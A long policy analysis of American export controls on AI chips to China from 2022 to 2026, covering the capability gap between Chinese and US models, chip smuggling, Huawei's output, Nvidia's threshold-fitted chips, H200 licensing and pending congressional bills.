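CAISI fits these values to the results of many models and then finds when American models had the same ability. On its scale, each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

DeepSeek's own tests put V4 only about two months behind. The choice of test explains much of the difference. On three public sets of mathematics problems, V4 scored within three percentage points of GPT-5.5, but both were close to full marks, so these tests could hardly show a gap. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and V4 44 percent. The private result is more trustworthy because developers cannot train a model on questions they have never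 seen.

Newer results point to a somewhat smaller gap. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months. In hacking skills, it matched an American model four months older. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag in hacking skills at six to seven months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

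Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, revived the argument that the gap with American models had closed. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it above GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and below only two newer American models. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cites Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who concluded that China had caught up. Yet *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a wide gap in hacking ability. In a simulated attack of 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models got past step 28. It gained full control of the target in none of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best models did so in about 20.

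In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on the CCP, warned that a six-month Chinese lag could no longer be assumed in cybersecurity. Its main example is a model from Zhipu, the maker of the GLM series, that reportedly matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview five months after that model appeared, which is close to a six-month lag. Ahmed (2026) suggests in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could instead grow to nine months. Most of the careful measurements in 2026 lie between four and eight months, but they cover only released models, not those American companies have yet to release.

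Some of China's progress may also rest on chips that the controls should have kept out. In February 2026 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. The official did not explain how the US government knew this or how DeepSeek had got the chips. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek had earlier tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's chips, but it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site and went back to Nvidia.

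### Why the gap does not measure the controls

DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) describes China as having gone from up to five years behind to a few months behind. This change alone does not show whether the controls worked, because computing power is only one of the things that determine how good a model is. Critics can still cite the narrower gap as proof that the controls failed, while defenders can point out that China is still behind.

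A rough calculation shows that the other factors make Chinese models better than chips alone would lead one to expect. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, 2025), a study for the Council on Foreign Relations. At that rate, an eight-month lag corresponds to a gap in computing power of about 2.6 to one (4.2^(8/12)). America's lead in total computing power is larger, at least five to one, even if every chip that Chinese companies rent counts as Chinese.

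Efficiency is one reason. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run of its V3 model in 2024. That run would take about 12 days on 10,000 H800s, less than a tenth of the number that Nvidia legally sold to China. Experiments and failed runs required additional chip time, but a few smuggled or legal clusters were clearly enough to develop a strong model in 2024. If DeepSeek's runs had since grown at McGuire's rate, a run at the end of 2026 would take almost seven months on the same cluster, and finishing it in six weeks would require 50,000 chips. A laboratory that relies on chips it acquired in 2023 is thus more constrained each year.

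Chinese developers also train their models on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation. The House committees accuse major Chinese developers of collecting these outputs through fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries. Distillation lets a developer skip some of the expensive trial and error, which narrows the gap with American models without any change in chip supply. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. That would make sense, because American companies block many requests for exploits, so their models' outputs would contain few to learn from.

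McGuire reports that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and attributes this mainly to the chip shortage. But American companies also have larger AI revenues and easier access to capital, so they would probably have outspent their rivals without any controls. Mistral, the leading French developer, trails the best American and Chinese models even though it can buy all the Nvidia chips it can afford.

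To isolate the effect of the controls, researchers would need to compare China with a China that could buy chips freely. The closest substitute is to study sudden changes in supply. For example, the remote-access rule of November 2026 should hurt developers that rent computing power abroad more than those with chips in China. If the rule has an effect, the next models from developers that rent abroad should be delayed or become more expensive to use, compared with those from the other group. Testing this requires knowing which chips each company uses, and few Chinese developers disclose that.

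For now, the best evidence that the controls constrain Chinese AI developers comes from what Chinese companies say and buy. McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly named computing power as its biggest constraint, including in a December 2025 technical paper. Chinese companies also pay far above the American price for smuggled servers, which they would not do if Huawei's chips were an adequate substitute.

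### Machines that need their makers

Unlike a chip, a chipmaking machine needs continuing support from the company that built it. The most advanced machines print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Each weighs about 180 tonnes and ships in about 40 freight containers, and ASML's engineers have to assemble and maintain it. No Chinese factory is known to have received one. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype with help from former ASML engineers, but that the prototype had not yet made a working chip.

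The effect shows up in Huawei's chips. Its manufacturer SMIC has to use older lithography machines, which can print finer lines only by exposing the same layer several times. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to. Each extra exposure slows production and adds chances for error. Errors are especially costly on large dies, because the share of dies without a defect falls roughly as

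yield = e^−(die area × defects per unit of area).

At an illustrative 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26 percent of 665-square-millimetre dies would be free of defects, compared with 45 percent of 400-square-millimetre dies. Huawei shrank its dies by about this much between its 2025 and 2026 models, and Epoch AI thinks it probably did so to raise yield.

The same arithmetic shows why a few leaked machines can do great damage. At a 45 percent yield, a standard silicon wafer would give about 64 good dies, enough for 32 of Huawei's two-die chips. At that rate, SMIC could make the logic dies for 1.5 million chips from about 47,000 wafers a year, a small share of a large factory's output.

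American machine makers have broken the rules too. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over machines that its Korean subsidiary had sent to SMIC without a licence in 2021 and 2022. The machines were worth about $126 million, so the penalty was twice their value, the legal maximum. If a seller made a profit of 30 cents on each dollar of such sales, an illegal sale would be worthwhile only when the chance of paying a fine that size was below 15 percent. Unlike a broker in Shenzhen, Applied Materials could not avoid paying. But SMIC had already had the machines for about four years.

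The larger leak is through legal sales. ASML still sells older lithography machines to Chinese factories that do not count as advanced, and China accounted for about a third of its revenue from new machines in 2025. SMIC's linked factories show that this classification can mean little. The MATCH Act, which is in the same House defence bill as the Chip Security Act, targets these sales. It would press allied governments to adopt American restrictions on key machines and their servicing. If those governments did not, Washington would apply its own rules to foreign makers.

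The servicing provision could matter more than the ban on sales because it covers machines already in China. Without spare parts and the maker's engineers, a factory's output should decline over time. However, the Dutch and Japanese governments would bear most of the policy's cost, and Chinese customers who lose their supplier have a strong incentive to finance a replacement.

### Self-sufficiency and lost income

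Analysts at CSIS, the Stimson Center in Washington and Chatham House in London have argued that the controls speed up China's drive to make its own chips and cost American firms income that they would spend on research. On this view, the controls brought Huawei demanding customers that years of official urging had not, because Chinese AI companies preferred Nvidia's chips and software as long as they could buy them. Epoch AI doubts that Huawei can catch up this decade but accepts that gaining these customers could help it. Each time a Chinese laboratory tries to run a model on Huawei's chips, it exposes faults in Huawei's software, and fixing them makes the chips more attractive to the next laboratory.

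China's drive for chip self-sufficiency began long before the AI chip controls. The government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, with about 139 billion yuan, and made chips a priority of its Made in China 2025 plan a year later. Huawei released the first version of its AI chip software in 2018, four years before Washington restricted the A100. China would evidently have pursued self-sufficiency anyway, but the controls may have made it try harder. The third round of the fund, in 2024, raised 344 billion yuan, slightly more than the first two rounds together.

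Selling China more chips would not necessarily slow the drive either. Beijing has at times discouraged companies from buying the American chips that Washington allowed. McGuire thinks this is a tactic to negotiate for better chips. If Beijing instead meant to protect Huawei's market, Washington's permission to sell would not have been enough for American companies to keep that market.

The argument about income applies more to companies that make chipmaking machines than to Nvidia. Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China before the controls, according to McGuire. But it has struggled to meet demand elsewhere, so it could usually sell the chips barred from China to other customers. Its research spending rose from $7.3 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023 to $12.9 billion two years later. Machine makers cannot replace Chinese customers as easily, since only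 a few companies in the world build advanced factories. A total ban would significantly reduce the money they have for research, so critics have a much stronger case against the MATCH Act than they do over Nvidia's lost sales.

### Huawei's output against the forecast

If the controls were rapidly making China self-sufficient, that should be visible in Huawei's output. McGuire made a forecast in December 2025 that can be checked against Epoch AI's later estimates.

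| | McGuire's median case | McGuire's aggressive case | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei AI chips, 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Huawei AI chips, 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 1.5 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, 2026 | under 3% | 4 to 5% | under 4% |

Huawei made twice as many chips in 2025 as McGuire's median case assumed, and twice the target of 400,000 that Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* had reported. The conclusion that Huawei would remain far behind Nvidia has held up better, because Nvidia's chips improved quickly. McGuire also correctly expected Huawei's 2026 chips to be slower than its best 2025 model.

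Jensen Huang has argued that speed per chip hardly matters. In an interview quoted in ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, he asked why China could not just use four or ten times as many chips. By peak speed at four bits, it takes almost seven of Huawei's new Ascend 950 chips to match one B300. Epoch AI assumes that an Ascend 950 costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000, so the Huawei chips would cost about $135,000. In April 2026 a smuggled B300 server cost $125,000 per chip in China, and in December sellers were asking $375,000. At the later price, Huawei's chips are much cheaper for the same peak speed, even allowing for the rest of the server. Chinese companies were still looking for B300s, which suggests that they could not get enough of Huawei's chips or could not use them well.

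Huawei could not make enough chips because it lacked high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside the processor. Leaks and delay had hidden this shortage until 2026. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before the United States restricted them in December 2024, and Huawei had its disputed dies from TSMC. Half of the 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 use a slower kind of memory. Most of the other half use stockpiled or smuggled stacks, and only about 240,000 chips use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory.

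Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, much depends on CXMT, China's largest memory maker. Analysts expect it to raise its production for high-bandwidth memory from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI estimates that even then, Huawei would make about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia if it relied on Chinese memory alone. If Huawei smuggled in ten times that much memory, at a cost of more than $40 billion, the figure would rise to about 11 percent.

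## How sellers responded to performance thresholds, 2022–2026

Chinese companies that could not get enough of Huawei's chips also bought the best American chips the rules allowed, and Nvidia designed several for that market. BIS changed its limits four times between October 2022 and January 2026.

| Rule | Limit | Chips above it | Sellers' offer below it | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence needed if TPP is at least 4,800 and the connection to other chips runs at 600 GB/s or more | A100 (4,992 and 600), H100 | A800 (4,992 and 400), H800 | After 12 months |
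| October 2023 | Licence needed from a TPP of 4,800, or less if performance density is high | A800, H800 | H20 (2,368) | After 18 months |
| April 2025 | Licence needed for the H20 and similar chips | H20 | RTX 6000D | Reversed within 4 months |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review if TPP is under 21,000 and memory speed under 6,500 GB/s | B200 (36,000 and 8,000) | H200 (15,800 and 4,800), AMD's MI325X (20,900 and 6,000) | None by early December 2026 |

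### October 2022: slower connections

BIS seems to have drawn the first limits around Nvidia's A100, which exceeded the limit on calculating speed by 4 percent and exactly met the limit on the speed of data exchange with other chips. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so Nvidia had to lower only one of the two speeds. By early November 2022, a month after the rule, it was offering the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data a third more slowly. Nvidia adapted the H100 in a similar way to make the H800. The H100 exchanged data at 900 GB/s. CSIS puts the H800's speed at 300 GB/s, but DeepSeek, which trained models on the chip, puts it at 400.

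Slow connections should hurt training most. According to DeepSeek's report on its V3 model, its engineers set aside 20 of each H800's 132 processing units, or 15 percent, to manage traffic between chips, though they would have needed some of those on an H100 too. Slow connections mattered less to a company running a finished model on a single server. CSIS also points out that a maker could sell chips whose connections the buyer could speed up after the sale.

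### October 2023: three chips under three limits

A year later BIS dropped the connection limit and added a limit on performance density. The lower TPP threshold of 1,600 applies only to chips that also have high performance density, though CSIS describes the change as a cut in the TPP threshold from 4,800 to 1,600. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned Nvidia that if it redesigned a chip around the new thresholds, "I'm going to control it the very next day".

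Nvidia already had three such chips in preparation. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, published their specifications in November 2023:

- the H20 had a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which chips of its density need a licence;
- the L20 had a TPP of 1,912, but its density of about 3.14 kept it below the 3.2 limit for chips that fast;
- the L2 was too dense for that, so Nvidia kept its TPP to 1,544, under the 1,600 at which the density limits begin.

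Nvidia did the same with gaming cards, which are exempt below a TPP of 4,800. The RTX 4090 exceeded that limit, so Nvidia sold China a slower version, the 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700. Its successor, the 5090 D, had a TPP of about 4,750. The A800 had been a third below its limit, but the H20 and the two gaming cards were within 1 to 2 percent of theirs.

Designing chips to fall just below the limits does not by itself show that the limits failed, because a chip 1 percent below a limit is hardly more dangerous than one 5 percent below it. How designers used the freedom the rule left them matters more. Because BIS had restricted arithmetic performance, Nvidia gave the H20, its chip for China, only 15 percent of the H100's TPP. But the H20's memory was 19 percent faster than the H100's, and with the connection limit gone, it had the H100's full 900 GB/s connection. Chinese companies bought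 almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and April 2025, according to Epoch AI. That works out at about $12,000 per chip.

### How many H20s match a B200?

On TPP the answer is simple:

36,000 ÷ 2,368 ≈ 15.2.

A buyer would therefore need 16 H20s to match one B200, but the real number depends heavily on the work.

| Measure | B200 | H20 | H20s per B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
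| TPP | 36,000 | 2,368 | 15 |
| Fastest calculation mode, trillion operations per second | 9,000 (4-bit) | 296 (8-bit) | 30 |
| Memory speed, GB/s | 8,000 | 4,000 | 2 |

Training takes more than 15 H20s to match one B200, because chips spend more time exchanging results when a calculation is split over more of them, and some sit idle while others finish. Fifteen H20s also draw about six times as much electricity as one B200.

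For running a finished model, one B200 can be worth fewer or more than 15 H20s. Speed depends mostly on memory while the model generates its answer, so two H20s can do roughly the work of one B200. Processing a long prompt depends on arithmetic instead. If the model uses 4-bit numbers, which the H20 has no special mode for, the B200 is worth up to 30 H20s. TPP does not reflect this advantage because it multiplies speed by bit length, which cancels the gain from using shorter numbers.

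The difference also explains why Chinese buyers wanted both lawful H20s and smuggled B200s. In July 2025 a smuggled B200 cost about $57,000, including its share of the server. The fifteen H20s needed to match its computing power would have cost about $180,000 without servers, so a developer training models had good reason to prefer the smuggled chip. A company that mainly needed memory speed could legally buy two H20s for $24,000.

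### April 2025: the H20 stopped and released

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered chips with similar memory or connection speeds, and the memory limit was reportedly 1,400 GB/s. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20s and parts it could no longer use. It also prepared the RTX 6000D, a card with ordinary graphics memory instead of the H20's fast stacked memory. Its memory reportedly ran at 1,398 GB/s.

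Few Chinese companies wanted the chip. *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reports that they were hoping Washington would allow something better. They had reason to, since the administration told Nvidia in July that it would license the H20 after all, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. Buyers can benefit from waiting when a performance limit may change within months.

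But by then Beijing was discouraging purchases of the H20. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth, or roughly 4,000 chips, in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

### Did the H20 stop increase smuggling?

A stricter threshold could partly defeat itself if Chinese companies turned to smugglers when they lost a legal supply. The spring of 2025 looks like a natural test. Between April and July, smugglers sold chips worth more than $1 billion in China, which Epoch AI converts to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents. Lawful H20 imports had previously averaged about 44,000 H100-equivalents a quarter, assuming they were spread over five quarters. The smuggled chips could have replaced the lost arithmetic speed almost exactly.

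Nobody made a comparable count for the three months before, so the $1 billion alone doesn't show an increase. Epoch AI's yearly estimates do rise, by about two-thirds in chips and threefold in computing power. But Epoch AI raised its upper limit on dealers' sales for exactly the months of the H20 stop. Part of the rise comes from that assumption, so the estimates are poor evidence about the cause.

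Two other things, both unrelated to the H20, happened at the same time. B200s, which made up more than half of the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's conversion, were becoming available. The Super Micro defendants may also have been hurrying to export before a separate rule on shipments to Southeast Asia took effect.

The later evidence is also ambiguous. Epoch AI notes that the July reversal at first seemed to reduce black-market demand, which supports the idea that buyers had been buying smuggled chips in place of H20s. Yet H20 sales barely resumed, and the markup on Nvidia's best servers fell from about 50 percent in July to about 15 percent late in the year. If the lack of H20s had been the main reason for smuggling, the markup would probably have stayed high, although those prices are for different models and Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. Smuggling probably grew in 2025,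 but the halt in H20 sales may have caused only a small part of the growth.

### January 2026: a limit fitted to the H200

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell the H200 and MI325X to China for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra, a site that carries law firms' articles. The January rule put this into effect. This time BIS set the limit to fit existing products, so the MI325X falls just under the TPP ceiling because of where BIS put the ceiling, not because AMD designed the chip to fit.

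BIS also tried to stop sellers from designing new chips to fit the thresholds. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a chip qualifies for the revised policy only if it was already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. Nvidia therefore can't use the policy to export a new China-only chip with a TPP of 20,999. BIS also requires applicants to explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch.

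Shipments are subject to laboratory tests, customer screening and a 50 percent cap. The exporter must also certify that Chinese orders will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them, and that no prohibited military or other end user is involved.

The 50 percent cap is a ratio, so it puts no fixed limit on China's computing power. If American customers bought two million H200s, China could buy one million. BIS can measure the ratio in chips or in total performance, according to Morgan Lewis.

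The laboratory test also allows the government to collect the 25 percent payment. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the government can tax imports. On 14 January 2026 the White House put a 25 percent tariff on chips in this performance range and exempted those for American data centres and most other domestic uses. An H200 made in Taiwan has to enter the United States for testing before it goes to China, so the importer pays the tariff, which is $6,750 on a chip worth $27,000. Because the government earns this money only when it approves a sale, it has a financial incentive to approve sales, which could conflict with the security purpose of the controls.

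### Chinese companies abroad

Under the rule, a Chinese company's office in Shanghai can apply for H200s under case-by-case review, but its subsidiary in Singapore still faces a presumption of denial for the same chip. The same presumption applies to anyone who wants to send the chip on to China from a third country.

On 31 May 2026 BIS issued its guidance on these overseas units, following concern that some had obtained Blackwell chips. The guidance confirmed that they needed a licence but left open what should happen to chips they already had. In July Representative Bill Huizenga asked Kessler why the guidance suggested that Chinese companies could keep Blackwells obtained through smuggling or loopholes. Kessler replied that companies without a licence should disclose the violation themselves, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).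 Huizenga called the answer unacceptable. Disclosure helps investigators, but China keeps the computing power unless the company also has to give up the chips.

### H200s licensed, shipped and accepted

The US government had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s by May 2026, and in July it approved three more buyers of advanced Nvidia and AMD chips, including a unit of the telecoms company ZTE. Although The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed staff to speed up the approvals, few of the chips have arrived.

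| Stage | Number of H200s |
|---|---|
| Licensed by Washington | Up to 100,000 for each of several companies; about 1 million if the first ten all got that much |
| Waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| Total that Beijing was reportedly prepared to approve, July 2026 | Fewer than 200,000 |
| In mainland China under licence, November 2026 | About 40,000, by Grunewald's estimate |

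The figure of 100,000 comes from Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) gives the two figures for Hong Kong and Beijing's approvals. Chinese officials want companies to train their models on the H200 and run them on Chinese chips where they can.

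The report of a Hong Kong stockpile comes from two anonymous sources and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $27,000 each, 600,000 H200s would be worth about $16 billion. Yet in August Nvidia was forecasting no data-centre revenue from China, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026). Most of the chips may have arrived after that, Nvidia may have counted the sales elsewhere, or the sources may be wrong.

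If the figure is roughly right, the stockpile holds almost as much computing power as Epoch AI's middle estimate for all smuggling through 2025. American export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips are already in the territory the controls cover. Running them all at full load would take more than 400 megawatts, so most are probably still in boxes. If Beijing lets them into the mainland, they could add as much to China's computing power as years of smuggling.

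The stockpile also changes how to interpret black-market prices. By the end of October 2026, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $850,000) in mainland China, three times as much as a year earlier. AsiaOne reports that small numbers of H200s were entering through intermediaries and indirect routes. Washington had licensed far more H200s than China had let in, so much of this premium was probably the price of getting around Chinese import limits rather than American export controls. This explanation does not apply to the B300, which Washington still refuses to license.

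### Workstation cards and a limit that ages

Because Chinese companies could not get enough H200s, they turned to a chip far below the January limit. Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reports that the three companies ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500 cards at about $11,400 each. Nvidia designed the card for workstations (powerful desktop computers), but the buyers mainly want it to run AI models. BIS's exemption for non-data-centre chips depends on what the maker designs and markets them for, so a large internet company can buy them for work it would otherwise do on data-centre chips.

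Orders from all Chinese customers exceeded six million cards, but Nvidia may fill only 5 to 10 percent of them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order* puts the share at 1 percent. At 10 percent, China would get 600,000 cards. If each had a TPP just under the exemption's limit of 4,800, they would add at most about 180,000 H100-equivalents, somewhat less than China got from the H20s it bought before April 2025. For now, Nvidia's production plans limit these sales more than the threshold does.

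The limits of 2022 and 2023 also became stricter as chips improved, even when BIS did not change them. A TPP of 4,800 was 96 percent of the A100's but is only 13 percent of the B200's. Nvidia's best chips went from the A100 to the B200 in about four and a half years, doubling their TPP roughly every 19 months. A fixed limit therefore denies China a larger share of the best available performance each year. Exporters also lose more sales as ordinary products such as gaming cards start to exceed the limit.

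Kessler defended the January change by saying that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology" in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The new ceiling of 21,000 is 58 percent of the B200's TPP. If Nvidia keeps improving its chips at the same pace, its best chip at the end of 2027 will have a TPP of about 130,000, and the ceiling will be 16 percent of that. The H20's TPP was almost the same share of the H100's.

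## Selling by stated purpose or barring sales above a threshold

Under the January 2026 policy, a Chinese company can buy H200s only if American officials accept its account of who it is and what it will do with the chips. Officials can test that account with an end-use check, in which an American export control officer visits the buyer. A check before the licence is granted should establish whether the company exists and plausibly needs the chips, and a check after delivery should establish whether the chips are there.

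Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the agency made a record 1,500 such checks in fiscal year 2023, according to the trade newsletter WTTL. BIS receives roughly 40,000 licence applications a year, so that is about one check for every 27 applications, across all goods and countries.

### Visits to buyers in China

American officers cannot visit a Chinese company unannounced. They send a request to China's Ministry of Commerce, which arranges the visit and sends its own officials along. The ministry can therefore delay a check indefinitely, and the buyer has time to prepare.

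In October 2022, after years of delayed checks, BIS introduced penalties for the delays. If a foreign government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which makes American goods harder to buy. After another 60 days, it can move the company to the Entity List, a more serious penalty. The Chinese ministry soon began to allow more visits, so the threat seems to have worked. Even so, a company with something to hide has two months before the first penalty and four before the second.

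Even an honest inspection reveals less about AI chips than about most goods. An officer looking at a milling machine can often tell from the parts beside it what the factory makes, but in a data centre the officer sees only racks. The chips may be ranking videos during the visit and simulating the airflow over a missile an hour later. Checking the software might not show what the chips are for, because engineers use the same kind of airflow program to design cars. The owner could log every job, but inspectors would have to trust the owner to keep the log accurately.

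The chips can be useful to an army without doing any military work, because models trained on them can be copied. A trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter takes up about a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in 13 minutes. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download, so a military institute could use one without the developer having lied about its customers.

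American officials have reportedly also missed things that a visit could have caught. According to Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, the New York Times found in November 2026 that the Commerce Department had approved H200 sales to New Matrix, a company whose Beijing-area office appeared vacant. Chinese corporate records linked New Matrix's owners to Wise Road Capital, a private equity fund that the department had blacklisted in 2024. A vacant office does not prove that a company is a front, since its staff may work at a data centre elsewhere, and the records concern the owners' other interests. But officials could have discovered both facts by visiting the office and reading public records before they approved the sales.

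Mistakes like this cannot have done much damage so far, because only about 40,000 licensed H200s had reached mainland China by then. But if Beijing admitted all of the million or so H200s that Washington may have licensed, and officials had misjudged the buyers of one in 20 chips, then about 50,000 would go to the wrong companies.

### Estevez's cut line

Estevez told the committee that BIS should stop trying to judge purposes and instead draw a "technological cut line", above which nothing may be sold to China. China's policy of civil-military fusion pushes companies and the armed forces to share technology, so Estevez could not tell how a given chip would be used there but was sure that some would be used for military work. A line is also easier for companies, which can see where it is and plan around it, and for enforcers, because controls on named companies are "whack-a-mole", with people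 setting up new companies to replace those listed. Rasser proposed the same rule for AI chips.

The claim that officials cannot verify how chips are used is the strongest part of this argument, at least for chips inside China. An inspection can confirm little more than that a server exists.

The claim about military use is a weaker argument for a firm line. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Nvidia has said the Chinese military has not bought its chips. Even if Estevez was right, knowing that some chips will serve the army does not show how many will. A weapons laboratory may need only a few hundred, which it could get from smugglers, so refusing to sell millions would be a clumsy way to stop it. A firm line can, however, limit the total computing power of a country whose companies and army share technology. That aim is a better reason for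 a firm line than preventing military end use, because every chip adds to the total, whoever buys it.

Companies can plan around a performance threshold only if it stays the same, and BIS has changed its thresholds. Such planning also has a drawback for Washington, because companies can design chips to stay under the threshold, as Nvidia did with the H20.

Barring sales above a threshold makes enforcement much easier inside China but only slightly easier elsewhere. If no company in Shanghai may have a B200, nobody has to investigate which Shanghai companies should be allowed one. But a seller in Malaysia still has to find out who is behind its customer, and new smuggling routes can still replace those that enforcers shut down there. Officials were already refusing nearly every application to send B200s to China when the Super Micro defendants allegedly shipped them.

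Barring sales of chips above a performance threshold removes licensing mistakes for those chips, but it does not stop smuggling. It could even encourage some, as the halt in H20 sales may have done in 2025.

### Three bills

The GAIN AI Act of 2025 had no firm threshold. It would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before exporting to China and other countries of concern, according to Lawfare, a site on national security law. China could still have bought whatever Americans did not want. The Senate passed the bill, but negotiators left it out of the final defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia had lobbied against it with White House backing. A year later Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee that America should always get the most advanced chips first and more of them than any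 other country, which is close to the principle of the GAIN AI Act.

The SAFE Chips Act, which senators introduced in early December 2025, would have set a firm threshold for 30 months. During that time, the Commerce Department would have had to refuse licences for any chip more advanced than those China could already get, which at the time meant roughly the H20. President Trump announced the H200 sales within days of the bill's introduction.

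The AI OVERWATCH Act is the bill most likely to become law. Representative Brian Mast introduced the first version in the House, and Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* groups it with the SAFE Chips Act. Republican Senator Jim Banks introduced a Senate version on 30 April 2026 with Democrat Elizabeth Warren as co-lead, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill.

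The US Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) has two tiers. "Covered" chips need a licence. The Act defines them using BIS's existing thresholds, such as a TPP of 4,800, and adds a test of memory and connection speed to catch chips that calculate slowly but have fast memory. BIS must refuse every licence application for "restricted" chips, which have either a TPP of at least 21,000, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 21. That density is just above the H200's, so the drafters evidently set the threshold with the H200 in mind, as BIS did in January.

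Chips that first went on sale after 1 January 2026 face a much lower limit. They are restricted at a TPP of 4,800 or more, or at a lower TPP if their density is high.

| Chip | Position under the Senate bill |
|---|---|
| H20 | Licence needed, because of its fast memory |
| H200 | Licence needed |
| B200 | Refused |
| New data-centre chip with a TPP of 5,000 | Refused |
| New chip with the H20's speed and density | Licence needed |
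| Workstation card not designed or marketed for data centres | Outside the bill |

The rule for new chips would stop Nvidia from designing another fast chip just under the ceiling. It would also make the regime stricter every year, because only models on sale before 2026 can use the ceiling of 21,000, and their makers will eventually stop producing them. Unless somebody changes the figures, the effective limit for China would gradually fall from 21,000 to 4,800.

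The bill names China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia as countries of concern. The Secretary of State could add others that are under a US arms embargo. Mast's original version also covered Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*, but the Senate text omits Venezuela. As under BIS's current rules, a Chinese firm's foreign subsidiaries would count as Chinese.

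On the day the bill became law, it would cancel every existing licence to sell covered chips to these countries, including those for H200s. Until two weeks after the Commerce Department had sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", BIS would have to refuse new applications within one business day. The bill sets no deadline for the strategy, so the department could write it in a month if it wanted to allow sales, or keep the temporary ban going by never finishing it.

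### Exceptions and the role of Congress

The exemption for workstation and gaming cards again depends on stated purpose, but this time the seller's. The Senate bill exempts a chip of any speed if its maker neither designs nor markets it for data centres. BIS's own rule caps that exemption at a TPP of 4,800. The cap would presumably remain, so faster cards would still need a licence, but the bill would not oblige BIS to refuse one. Chinese internet companies have already ordered millions of workstation cards mainly to run AI models, so a maker's marketing is a poor guide to how buyers use its chips.

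Another exemption would help American cloud companies abroad by letting a "trusted United States person" send chips to its own data centres in most countries without the usual licence. To qualify, the company would have to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States, screen its customers and submit to yearly audits. Investors based in countries of concern could own no more than 10 percent of it. The exemption would not apply to data centres in China or any other country in Group D:5.

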